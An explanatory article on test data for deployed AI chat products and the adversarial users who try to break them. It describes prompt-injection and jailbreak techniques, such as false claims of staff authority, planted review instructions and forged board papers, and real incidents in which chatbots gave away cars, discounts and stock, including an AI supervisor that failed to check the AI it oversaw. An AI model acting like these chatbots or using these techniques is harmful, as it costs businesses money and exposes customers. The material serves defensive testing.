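# Adversarial users in test data for deployed AI products

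## Test data for a deployed AI product, and the users who try to break it

Before selling a product based on a large language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more of it), a company tests the product on a set of inputs. It tests the product again when something changes. Most of the inputs imitate customers who want the product to work, but some have to imitate people who want it to misbehave, for example by paying out money it shouldn't or revealing another customer's address. Testers collect and grade the two kinds of input differently, partly because they are testing a whole product and not only the model inside it.

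### What an application adds to a model

Take an online furniture shop with a chat assistant on its website. The shop is invented, and so is every figure about it. The assistant answers questions about products and delivery, looks up orders, and can refund up to 200 euros without asking anyone. At its centre sits a model that the shop rents from a model developer. Around the model the shop has put a good deal of its own:

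- instructions (the "system prompt") that set the assistant's tone and list what it must not discuss;
- a search over help pages, product descriptions and customer reviews, whose results the software pastes into the model's input next to the customer's question (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG);
- two tools, meaning pieces of ordinary code that the model can call, one to look up an order and one to issue a refund;
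- filters that screen what customers write and what the assistant sends back;
- business rules, such as a 30-day limit on returns.

The application is all of this together. A customer never meets the model alone.

Model developers often publish safety test scores for their models, but *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the shop can't assume those scores apply to its own product. The paper, written at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, cites earlier experiments in which the added layers changed how a model behaved. For example, further training on harmless data weakened a model's safety training, and small changes to the system prompt could do the same.

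*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested how retrieval affects safety by putting 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first alone and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia attached. Eight of the eleven behaved markedly differently with the paragraphs, with large increases in unsafe answers. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, refused almost every question asked alone, but its rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% when the paragraphs were added. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained dangerous content, and Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time when the paragraphs were harmless. When An and colleagues read through a sample, they found models using harmless material in harmful ways, and adding knowledge of their own despite an instruction to use only the documents. They conjecture that safety training covers questions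 asked alone and doesn't carry over to summarising documents, because the task is too different.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated the possible causes by controlling which documents the models received. It gave five open models the same harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a set that included the answer, a set on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. Every model did worst when the documents included the answer. Random documents did not make the results worse, so longer input alone is not the cause. On-topic documents without the answer had a mixed effect. Three models fell back to roughly their baseline or below it, while one, Qwen-2.5-7B, stayed above it. This somewhat weakens the earlier finding, since harmless text had little effect on most of these models.

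For a team choosing a model, the models' ranking may matter more than the percentages. An and colleagues concluded that the safest model alone will probably be the safest with retrieval, and in the newer data the top model stayed on top. But Qwen ranked third of five without documents and last with either kind of relevant document. A good model score is therefore some evidence about the application, but it can be misleading. Neither study used current models, and some models held up well, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate staying very low throughout, so the exact figures are not a reliable guide to a product on sale today.

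A plainer reason to test the whole application is that safety scores for models don't cover a business's own rules. They cover things like weapons advice and hate speech. The shop also cares whether its assistant refunds an order that arrived 47 days ago, and no model developer can have tested for that, because the rule exists only at the shop. Goh and colleagues give the similar example of a company that might want its refund chatbot to avoid any conversation about self-harm, for liability reasons. A general-purpose safety classifier would pass a kind and sensible reply, but the company would count it as a failure.

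They advise treating the application as a black box, which means sending in what a user would send and judging what comes out. They add that these tests complement the model developer's own tests but do not replace them. That seems right, if only because a furniture shop can't search for every way to get weapons advice out of a model it rents.

### One test case in full

A test case consists of an input, the context in which the application receives it, and a statement of what the application should and should not do. An invented one for the shop might look like this:

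| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | "The desk is too wide for my room. Can I send it back and get my money?" |
| Context | The customer has logged in. The order record shows one desk, 180 euros, delivered 47 days ago. The return period is 30 days. There are no earlier messages. |
| The application should | Look up the order, explain that the return period has ended, and offer to pass the question to a member of staff. |
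| The application should not | Call the refund tool, promise a refund, or make up an exception to the rule. |

If the desk had arrived 12 days ago, the assistant should accept the return, even though the customer's words would be the same, so the test case has to include the context. The last row needs the same care, because an assistant that politely refuses but still calls the refund tool has failed, and a tester who reads only the reply will miss the failure.

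### Typical, edge-case and adversarial inputs

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends including typical, edge and adversarial cases in test data. The desk request can be written in all three forms with the same order record.

The message in the table is typical. An edge case is rare, but the customer wants nothing improper, as in "hi, biurko za duże, order 40771 or 40717?? can i return + where is my lamp". This customer mixes Polish with English, isn't sure of the order number and asks two things at once. OpenAI lists all of these difficulties (several languages, typing errors, more than one question in a message) among those that cause trouble for real products.

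In the adversarial form, the customer knows that the 30 days have passed and poses as an employee with the authority to waive the rule. The message may be fluent and polite, and look much more normal than the one about the lamp. An adversarial user deliberately tries to make the product do what its owner forbids, rather than using it for its intended purpose, however clumsily, as an ordinary user does.

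OpenAI's guide lists jailbreak attempts as edge cases, alongside harmless requests such as asking for bullet points. It also warns against test sets that do not faithfully reproduce production traffic. That is sound advice for typical inputs, but a team that applied it to attacks would include them only as often as they occur in production. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* instead has testers choose inputs that are likely to cause problems.

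Google also distinguishes explicitly from implicitly adversarial queries. Explicit ones contain language that breaks the product's policies, or try to trick the model into an unsafe answer. Implicit ones look innocent but touch on sensitive matters such as health, finance or religion. For example, a parent might ask the furniture assistant whether a bunk bed is safe for a child who has seizures. The question belongs in the test set because a careless yes could get the child hurt, even though the parent means no harm. Google's phrase "malicious or inadvertently harmful input" covers such cases, so "adversarial" here describes what an input may cause, whatever the sender's motives. Testers do better to record possible harm and intent separately, because the parent should get careful help and the false employee should get a refusal.

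### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and red teaming

In its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) splits an attack into a goal, which is what the attacker wants from the product, and a technique, which is the kind of manipulation used to get it. For the false employee, the goal is a late refund and the technique is a false claim of authority. Each pairing of the same goal with a different technique, such as an appeal to pity or a request in disguised spelling, makes a new test.

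A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model drop its restrictions. Prompt injection is text that the application wrongly treats as instructions. This is possible because the software joins the shop's instructions, the retrieved documents and the customer's message into one input, and the model can treat text from one as if it came from another.

In direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious instructions, while in indirect prompt injection, someone plants them in material that the application will read later. For example, a dishonest supplier might write a product review that tells the assistant to recommend the supplier's sofa. When a customer later asks for advice on sofas, the search retrieves the review and the assistant follows the planted instruction. The customer is the victim in this case. IMDA wants teams to test both routes, since a filter on customers' messages may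 miss text that arrives through a document.

IMDA treats "jailbreak" as the common name for direct injection. The two overlap, but a user may get past a model's restrictions with a long fictional story that contains no fake instructions, and the sofa review is an injection that needn't involve any safety restriction.

Red teaming means having people or programs act as attackers to find failures. IMDA uses the term more broadly, to include harmless probing. A red team can change its approach after each reply, whereas a fixed test set can only repeat attacks that somebody has already thought of. Testers can then turn the failures a red team finds into test cases and run them on the next version.

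### Misuse cases and operational profiles

Software engineers were drawing this distinction decades ago. For ordinary use, Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, explained how to build an operational profile, a numerical description of how people will use a system. Testers then divide their effort in proportion to expected use. If 40% of the furniture shop's messages concerned delivery (an invented figure), about 40% of the tests would too. If the schedule runs out and the company ships anyway, the most-used operations have had the most testing. Musa recalled in *The Operational Profile* (1996) that the original purpose was to make tests as realistic as possible. Such a profile has no obvious place for someone who searches for the one rarely used operation to exploit.

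Security researchers adapted a standard design tool, the use case, to describe attacks. A use case describes one complete interaction with a system, such as withdrawing cash from a machine. McDermott and Fox (1999), in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, defined an abuse case as a complete interaction whose results harm the system or somebody with a stake in it. Under this definition, obtaining a secret key is not an abuse case by itself, but using the key to read a message or change data, or posting it in public, is. In their example of a laboratory for students, a student who might copy another's work appears as a separate character, Malicious Student, even though the same person also appears as Student. An abuse case must also describe the attacker's resources, skills and objectives, whereas a use case needs only a brief description of its user.

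The term "misuse case" comes from Sindre and Opdahl's *Eliciting Security Requirements by Misuse Cases* (2000). Their later paper, *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, describes it as a function that the system should not allow, and gives the example of an online shop where customers register, browse and order while a "crook" tries to flood the system or steal card details. Their template for a misuse case has fields for the business rules it breaks, the worst outcome if it succeeds, and what the system should guarantee if it fails. An adversarial test case for a chat assistant needs much the same information.

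Two of their observations apply closely to AI products. The first is that many threats work largely through a system's normal functions, as in the late refund example, where the attacker uses the same refund tool as everyone else. The second is that some misuse is accidental, a point they made many years before Google described implicitly adversarial queries.

### What Singapore's starter kit asks for

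IMDA wrote the kit mainly for teams that are about to release an application. It is voluntary, and it draws heavily on practitioners' experience, including a pilot in which more than 30 companies took part in testing real products. Teams first decide which risks matter for their product and set a pass mark, then run the tests, then compare. The kit covers five risks:

| Risk | What goes wrong | At the furniture shop (invented) |
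|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | The application gives false or made-up information | It quotes a 60-day return period |
| Bias in decision making | Its decisions are systematically unfair to some group | It offers goodwill vouchers less often to customers with foreign names |
| Undesirable content | It produces harmful, illegal or policy-breaking content | It insults a customer |
| Data leakage | It reveals sensitive information | It reads out another customer's address |
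| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | An attack overrides its safety mechanisms | It pays a late refund to someone who poses as staff |

Only the last risk mentions attackers in its name, but the kit also covers them under other risks. For undesirable content and data leakage, IMDA has testers measure how easily someone can get the application to produce the bad output, and whether the application has become so cautious that it no longer helps with legitimate requests.

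Teams first test the whole application as a black box, much as Goh and colleagues recommend. They then examine the parts, for instance by switching off a filter and comparing results. IMDA advises examining the parts even when the overall results look fine, because an application can give the right answer after retrieving the wrong documents.

The test data should reflect the different ways people will use the product. IMDA's list of these includes "benign and malicious users" as well as novices and experts. IMDA says there is no set number of prompts to test, but suggests at least 30 to 50 for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one.

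IMDA sets no universal pass mark and lets teams adjust their effort to the product. In its example of a medical chatbot for internal use, adversarial prompts could be less of a concern than wrong advice. They are more of a concern when a product is open to the public or connected to other systems. The furniture assistant is both, since anyone with a browser can reach it and it can issue refunds.

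## Who attacks deployed products, and what they want

To write realistic attacks, the furniture shop's team needs to know who would attack a chat assistant and what they would hope to get. The public evidence is a small set of incidents, most of which became known because the attackers posted screenshots. This skews the record towards attacks that make a good story and away from those that attackers have good reason to keep quiet about, such as talking a chatbot into an undeserved refund.

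### Pranks and screenshots

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Within a day it was posting racist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company had built filters, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested the bot before release. It blamed a coordinated attack by some of Tay's users, and admitted that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. It also said the stress tests were meant to make conversations with Tay a positive experience, which is mostly a concern for ordinary users. The attackers gained only the spectacle, and Microsoft lost the product and had to apologise in public.

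The attack on a Chevrolet dealer's website in late 2023 began with a genuine car shopper. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was browsing the site of a dealer in Watsonville, California, when he noticed that its chat window ran on ChatGPT. Out of curiosity, he asked it to write some computer code, and it did. He posted screenshots, somebody copied them to X, and other people came to see what they could make the chatbot do.

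One of them was Chris Bakke, who used a direct prompt injection. He typed a new rule for the chatbot to follow, then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, which cost more than $76,000 according to Upworthy. The chatbot accepted. The dealer did not honour the deal, but Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot, shut it down on that dealer's site.

Another visitor, Colin Fraser, made an attack that may matter more to a shop. The Decoder reported that he posed as a manager at the dealership and got the price of a Chevrolet Trax reduced from $18,633 to $17,300, with a resort weekend and other extras included. A discount of about 7% looks like ordinary haggling, and plenty of shops would allow it, whereas nobody would take a one-dollar car for a real sale. A tester who checked only the percentage would pass the conversation and miss the free extras.

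Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, told Business Insider that the visitors had kept trying for hours and that most of their attempts had failed. The reporters looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused. Screenshots leave out these failures, so they don't show how often attacks work. Horwitz also said that normal shoppers don't behave this way and instead ask about things like a brake light or a service appointment. He is surely right, which means a test set modelled on normal shoppers would have given Fullpath no warning.

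Some pranks need no knowledge of language models. United Nations University's *A Bold Leap into AI and a Quick Course Correction* mentions people who ordered 18,000 waters from the fast-food chain Taco Bell's AI ordering system. Any sensible limit on quantities would have caught the order, if it had been tested.

### Customers after a better price

The clearest example of an attack for money is also one of the least certain. In February 2026 the owner of a small British business wrote on Reddit that a customer had persuaded his chatbot to offer 25% off, bargained it up to 80%, and placed an order of more than £8,000. According to Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*, the owner tried to cancel the order, and the customer threatened to take him to the small claims court. The owner expected to lose thousands of pounds on materials alone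 if he had to deliver. The newspaper relied only on his account and did not report how the dispute ended.

If the story is true, the customer needed persistence but no technical skill. He may also not have been an adversarial user, since someone who haggles may not know that the owner has set a limit. Perhaps he thought 25% was a fair request and realised somewhere on the way to 80% that he was dealing with a machine that wouldn't refuse. The shop's loss would be the same whatever he intended, so the case is worth testing.

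Such a promise may or may not bind the business. The Chevrolet dealer did not honor its one-dollar deal. Air Canada's chatbot told an honest passenger about a partial refund that did not exist. Fast Company recounts that the airline argued the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and held the company responsible for what its website told customers. A customer who had tricked the chatbot would presumably have a weaker claim, but the business would have to prove the trick.

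### Free use of somebody else's model

Some people try to use a company's chat assistant as a free general assistant for homework or programming. Model developers charge for heavy use of their best models, but the company pays for every answer its chat assistant gives.

Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, which the company renamed Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, attracted this kind of user in late 2025 and early 2026. Amazon says that Rufus drew on several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Fast Company reports that Reddit users claimed only a simple keyword filter blocked their access to the model, and that researchers at Lasso Security got Rufus to answer almost any question. In one test, Rufus refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing but listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals, a different and worse kind of failure than giving free homework help.

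The evidence that ordinary people could reliably get Amazon's Rufus to answer unrelated questions is weaker than the headlines suggest. Reporters at Tom's Hardware tried it in March 2026 for *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken*. Rufus compared two processor designs on the first attempt, began answering a question about the AI market but stopped, and then resisted nearly everything else. One reader pointed out that comparing processors is a reasonable thing to ask of a shop that sells computers. Each unrelated answer costs Amazon something to produce, but none of these reports gives a figure.

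The law may not deter such users much. Lawyers interviewed for Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* thought that using a public chatbot for other purposes was unlikely to break the American law against unauthorised access to computers. One compared it to taking too many free samples of cheese. A company could complain that the user broke its terms of use, but would have trouble showing what it had lost. Openly inviting others to do the same carries more legal risk.

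### Attacks that may never have happened

In spring 2026 a wave of posts claimed that McDonald's customer-service assistant would debug computer code. Many of them offered the same image as proof. A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence that the assistant had done so, and that the screenshots were probably fake. The denial is not strong evidence either, since it comes from one unnamed person.

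Reports conflict on whether people got programming help from Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's assistant. In March 2026 a post appeared to show Pepper answering programming questions. A Chipotle spokesperson told the magazine *CIO* that the post was "Photoshopped", and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could write code. But Gizmodo reported that developers had used Pepper for free programming help, that one had connected it to a coding program, and that Chipotle then changed the product to stop them. CX Foundation (2026) also wrote that Chipotle had fixed the problem. The spokesperson's claim is inconsistent with the reported fix, because a bot that can't write code would not need one. Gizmodo named the developers and described the code they had published, which gives its account some support, but it did not report testing Pepper.

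A real attack may stop working within a day. When The Autopian tried the Chevrolet chatbots about a day after the first reports, the chatbots refused every question unrelated to cars. The reporters said they could not prove the earlier failures had happened.

For these reasons the furniture shop's team should reproduce a reported attack on a test copy of its own assistant before adding it to the test set. The team should try several times, because a model's answers vary, and save the whole conversation along with the version of the application. A screenshot usually isn't a complete test case, because it lacks the earlier messages and the state of the user's account. If the test set fills up with attacks that never worked on any product, the assistant will pass them all, and its score will be very little evidence that it is safe.

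The team can still take an attacker's goal from a doubtful report. Somebody will eventually ask the furniture assistant to write code, whether or not anyone got McDonald's chatbot to write any. The team can write its own attack with that goal and label it as invented.

### The vending machine in the newsroom

In late 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* attack a product that handled real money. A modified version of Claude, called Claudius, ran a vending machine in the newsroom. It ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office chat system. Joanna Stern wrote the *Journal*'s account, which the Greek newspaper *To Vima* republished.

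Claudius followed its rules while only a handful of people could talk to it. Then the newspaper opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One reporter, Katherine Long, used more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a day of free goods. A colleague invented a company rule requiring Claudius to stop charging, and all prices dropped to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

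Anthropic brought in a newer model and added a second AI system to act as Claudius's chief executive. This arrangement held for a while. Long then produced forged company papers and minutes of a fictitious board meeting at which the board suspended the chief executive's powers. The two systems discussed the papers, accepted them, and made everything free again. Long used her knowledge of how boardroom coups work and needed no expertise in machine learning.

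Stern called the experiment a complete disaster, while Anthropic's Logan Graham saw every failure as something to fix. He also told her that this version of Claude had fewer safeguards than the public version, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) confirms that the company had added no new defences against jailbreaks. Anthropic and its partner, Andon Labs, suspected that the long conversations had contributed to the failures, because the model loses track of its goals as the text gets longer. The journalists had also been invited to misbehave and risked nothing by doing so. The experiment therefore gives a good idea of what patient people can achieve against a weakly defended product, but it doesn't show how many customers would try.

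The same project had been doing better in Anthropic's own offices, where it had mostly stopped having weeks with a loss. Better tools and stricter procedures helped. But Anthropic acknowledges that staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from bored attackers rather than a more robust product. The company went to the newspaper partly because its own staff had stopped trying so hard. A furniture shop that relies on the same few employees to attack every new version could likewise think its product has improved when the employees have only lost interest.

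Adding an AI supervisor in the role of chief executive did not solve the problem either. Anthropic found that discounts fell by about 80% after the supervisor arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. The supervisor and the AI it oversaw ran on the same underlying model, so they shared many weaknesses.

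### What attackers say about their motives

*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) gives a more direct view of motives. It draws on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models, most of them in their own time. The researchers held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked each to suggest others. The group included research scientists, an artist, a professional security tester and a cannabis farm's inventory manager.

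Most attackers were curious or having fun. Many also worried about the harm AI systems might do and wanted to show that the safeguards were weak. Some attacked models for a living or hoped to be hired to do it, and many mentioned the attention a good result earned on social media. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on one attack, or up to a day if they planned to write about it. They borrowed freely from one another, so a newcomer could start with attacks others had already worked out.

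All of the interviewees said they meant no harm. But Inie and colleagues were studying people who share their attacks openly, and they acknowledge that interviewees would be unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The sample probably describes the people who attacked the Chevrolet chatbot fairly well, but the furniture shop can't learn much about fraud from it. The interviews are also almost four years old, and the models these people attacked generally couldn't issue refunds.

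Drawing on their interviews, Inie and colleagues distinguish the person who prompts the model from the person who suffers the result, which is useful for setting priorities. If someone spends twenty messages goading a chatbot into an insult that nobody else sees, there is little harm, though the company might still mind because the user can publish it. But another person whose private data appears in the twentieth message is harmed regardless of the effort it took to extract.

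### Foreseeable misuse in European law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as using an AI system in a way that departs from its intended purpose but that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition doesn't mention the user's motives, so it can cover both honest mistakes and deliberate tricks.

The term matters most for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Article 9 requires providers of these systems to assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A separate article on cybersecurity requires the systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. After the incidents above, a provider would find it hard to argue that a user posing as a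 manager was unforeseeable.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on July 27. It moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

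An assistant that answers questions about sofas is almost certainly not high-risk, so the furniture shop would not have a legal duty to assess foreseeable misuse. That could change if the shop let the assistant decide which customers may pay in instalments, because assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Even for a product outside the list, it is sensible to consider everything people can be expected to do with the system, and not only what its owner built it for.

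### The furniture shop's attackers

The shop's assistant is allowed to look up orders, refund returns within 30 days, and give discounts of up to 10%. It handles 100,000 sessions a month. The user is adversarial in 1 of every 2,000 sessions, or 50 a month. All these figures are invented.

Fifty sessions may come from fewer than 50 attackers, since a patient person may return several times. One session may also contain several attacks. Attacks are unlikely to be spread evenly over time. A popular screenshot sent a crowd to one dealer's website, and Fullpath first noticed its problem through an automatic alert about the unusual traffic. The furniture shop might see a handful of attacks in most weeks and then hundreds in an afternoon.

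The table lists five goals such people might have and what each attacker would need. The entries draw on the incidents, but they are judgements about an invented shop.

| Goal | Knowledge | Patience | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undue money, such as a late refund or a 40% discount | The shop's rules and how its staff talk; little about language models | High if the order is large | The chat window, usually with an account and a real order |
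| Another customer's data | A few facts about the victim, such as a name or an order number | High, with repeated attempts on one victim or many | The chat window; perhaps the attacker's own account |
| Free general computing | None to ask for homework help; programming skill to connect the assistant to other software | Low for a single question; high for a programmer who expects to reuse the connection | The chat window, or the connection behind it; no order needed |
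| An embarrassing screenshot | Often none, since the attacker can copy an idea from social media | Minutes to an afternoon | The chat window |
| Prohibited content, such as instructions for making a weapon | Some familiarity with jailbreaks | Often low, since other chatbots may be easier to misuse | The chat window |

These details, like those McDermott and Fox asked for, affect how the team writes each test case. An attacker who wants a late refund should have an account, an order that arrived 47 days ago, and enough messages to try pity and then a false claim of authority. If the team gives this attacker a single message and no order history, it tests an attack that is easier to resist than the real one. A single message may be enough for the attacker who wants a screenshot.

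The attacker's goal also determines what the tester has to check. If the attacker wants a screenshot, the reply itself is the harm, even if the shop would never honour the offer in it. If the attacker wants money they aren't owed, the tester must also check whether the refund tool ran or the discount reached the order. If the attacker wants free computing, one homework answer costs very little but many add up, so the team may care more about whether the application limits repeated use than about whether it refused politely.

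The incidents support the entries on money, computing and screenshots reasonably well, but not the entry on other customers' data. None of the incidents involved a customer's records, and Horwitz told Business Insider that the Chevrolet chatbot had never disclosed confidential data. But a data thief has no reason to publish a screenshot, and the shop's assistant can look up orders that include names and addresses. The team should still test this goal thoroughly, because the shop can't undo a leaked address the way it can cancel a bad discount.

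People's goals also change. White was looking for a car before he became curious about the chatbot, and a customer who finds that the furniture assistant will write a poem may then ask it for a free lamp. The dishonest sofa supplier also wants money but never uses the chat, so the team has to put that attack in a product review and have an ordinary customer ask the question.

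## Why a sample of ordinary use does not cover adversarial use

The easiest way to build a test set for a live product is to draw a random sample from its logs. This works well for the furniture shop's ordinary customers, because the sample contains the questions they ask in roughly the right proportions. It works badly for attackers because they are rare, look for the product's weaknesses, and copy one another. If rarity were the only problem, a team could overcome it with effort.

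### Attackers rarely turn up in a random sample

In the invented shop, the user is adversarial in 1 of every 2,000 sessions, so a session picked at random has a probability of 0.9995 of being ordinary. If the team picks 1,000 sessions, the probability that all of them are ordinary is

0.9995^1000 ≈ 0.61

The team therefore has a 61% chance of finding no attackers, a 30% chance of finding one, and a 9% chance of finding more. It would need about 6,000 sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

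One attack is not enough for a test set. Suppose the team wants 300, so that each of the five goals in the earlier table could have 60. On average, it would have to collect 300 × 2,000 = 600,000 sessions, or six months of the shop's traffic, and then find the attacks among them. Reading the sessions at a minute each would take 10,000 hours. The 300 attacks also wouldn't divide evenly between the goals. If one attacker in 50 is after another customer's data (this figure is also invented), six months of logs will contain about six such attempts.

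The calculation assumes that the team draws at random from the whole period. Attacks tend to come in bursts, so 1,000 consecutive sessions from a quiet day are even more likely to contain none. The calculation also depends on the invented rate. With ten times as many attackers, the chance of finding no attacks in 1,000 sessions falls to 0.7%, but the team should still expect only five, or one for each goal.

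Teams already have ways to test ordinary inputs that are rare. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes testing a system that judges whether a string in code is a real password or key. The engineers wanted test data that resembled production, but they wrote artificial examples for cases that were rare or hard to collect, such as unusual formatting or missing context. The furniture shop could do the same for a customer who needs a wardrobe delivered to an island with no road. If attackers differed from other customers only in being rare, the team could cover them by writing 300 attacks once.

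### Attackers look for the weak points

Random sampling works for ordinary use because ordinary requests arrive largely independently of the product's faults. A customer who asks whether a desk will fit through a narrow door does not know where the assistant is weak. If the assistant mishandles 1 in 100 questions about delivery, a random sample of those questions will show about the same failure rate that customers experience.

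An attacker reads the assistant's reply and adjusts the next message. If the assistant explains that only staff can waive the return period, the attacker learns to pose as staff. If it then asks for a reason, the attacker makes one up. The inputs in an attack therefore depend on the assistant's defences. When the shop rewrites the assistant's instructions or adds a filter, ordinary customers keep asking the same questions but attackers change what they send, so a log of attacks on the old version may not show how people would attack the new one.

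A customer also usually stops writing once the assistant has helped, while an attacker continues until it fails or the attacker gives up. The reporter who talked the newsroom vending machine into giving its stock away sent more than 140 messages. A fault triggered by only one phrasing in 1,000 may hardly matter to customers, but someone looking for it could find it in an evening.

Ordinary customers adapt too. They rephrase a question after an unhelpful answer, learn which words get them a human agent, or haggle for a bigger discount, as the small British shop's customer did. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI in realistic settings, recommends observing people over several sessions, partly to see how they adapt to the technology. But customers' adjustments mostly lead to requests that the product handles well, so collecting more of their sessions won't make up for a lack of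 attackers, who adapt towards requests that it handles badly.

Security researchers who tested published defences in 2025 found that many defences that had stopped a fixed list of attacks failed once attackers could adapt to them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that teams go beyond static tests of single messages, because some behaviour appears only in sustained use. A fixed list is still useful for checking that old vulnerabilities have not returned, but passing it does not show that a product can resist other attacks.

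### A published trick spreads

A crowd came to the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot because somebody had posted screenshots. Interviews from 2022 and 2023 showed that people who attack language models as a hobby borrow freely from one another. So a technique that nobody has used on the furniture assistant in six months could become the most common one by evening. If a popular post leads 400 people (an invented number) to try it, the shop will see eight months' worth of attacks in an afternoon. A team that had chosen its test cases in proportion to past attacks would have left that technique out.

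Ordinary demand changes too, but the shop can usually see the change coming. Returns rise after Christmas, and a safety recall on a bunk bed could bring hundreds of identical questions in a day, but the shop will usually know about the recall before its customers do. Those questions would also multiply however well the assistant answered them, whereas people copy a trick because it works, or appears to. Copying therefore adds to the inputs the assistant is most likely to handle badly.

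The evidence that tricks spread is weaker than the argument for rarity or search. It rests on a few incidents, which became known because they spread. Publicity also helps the defender, so a famous trick may soon stop working, as it did on the Chevrolet chatbots, but a refund trick that five people share privately could work for months without anyone at the shop noticing. Past counts would mislead the team in either case, because they would miss a sudden surge of people trying a famous trick and underestimate the number using a private one.

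### Two kinds of coverage

These differences affect almost everything about how a team builds a test set and reads the results.

| | Ordinary use | Adversarial use |
|---|---|---|
| What the team samples | Real sessions, or close imitations of them | Pairings of goals and techniques, plus fresh attempts by people or programs that react to the replies |
| What counts as representative | The mix of test cases matches the mix of requests in production | The set includes every goal an attacker could plausibly have, tried in varied ways and with persistence, however rare it is today |
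| What one failure means | Some share of customers will probably meet the same problem | There may be a way in, which the same person or others can use again |
| How fast the set ages | Slowly, as products, seasons and customers change | Quickly, with each change to the defences and each newly published trick |
| What the average tells you | Roughly how often customers will meet a failure | How the application did against this particular list |

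Matching test data to production takes care because, as GitHub found, a tidy data set can make the task easier than it is in real use. In real code, the string the system had to judge was often near others that looked more like passwords, and the model sometimes explained its verdict on the wrong string. Test examples with a single obvious candidate would have hidden this fault. A furniture shop would make the same mistake if it corrected the spelling in its customers' messages before using them as test data.

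Teams need to rerun both ordinary and adversarial test sets after a change. GitHub's team repeated its tests whenever it made a meaningful change to the prompt, the model or the surrounding logic. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) likewise treats red teaming as a cycle, especially when the application's structure changes. A team can mostly rerun its old cases for ordinary use, but it also needs new adversarial cases, because a change in the defence changes what a sensible attacker would try.

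The row on averages is the easiest to misread, because both kinds of test produce a percentage. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency. The guidance separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. If the furniture assistant answers 95% of 500 randomly chosen delivery questions correctly, the shop can estimate the assistant's accuracy on delivery questions in general, give or take about two percentage points.

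A team has no such stable population of attacks to sample. Suppose 5 of 100 attacks succeed. If the team adds 100 old attacks that all fail, the success rate drops from 5% to 2.5%, though the product is no safer than before. *A Systematic Review* warns against comparing different applications on a loosely defined attack success rate, partly because the result depends so much on how well the testers probe.

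### NIST's pilot with attackers and regular users

NIST has tried both kinds of testing on the same products, in a pilot for a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The pilot report appeared in November 2025. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe how five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested in three scenarios. Each scenario was a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk:

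| Scenario | What the application should do | What a failure stands for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a television series without revealing anything after a chosen episode | Releasing protected information, such as private data or dangerous knowledge |
| Meal Planner | Suggest meals that suit the user's diet and allergies | Serving some groups of people worse than others |
| Pathfinder | Plan a trip with real places and workable routes | Stating false information confidently |

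The stand-ins let NIST avoid testing with real personal data. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that a test about fictional characters can show whether a model withholds protected information. An application broke the rules, which NIST calls guardrails, if it gave away a spoiler or withheld information that the user was allowed to have. An assistant that refused to talk about television would therefore have failed.

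The plan required every application to go through three levels of testing, and they differed mainly in who wrote the messages:

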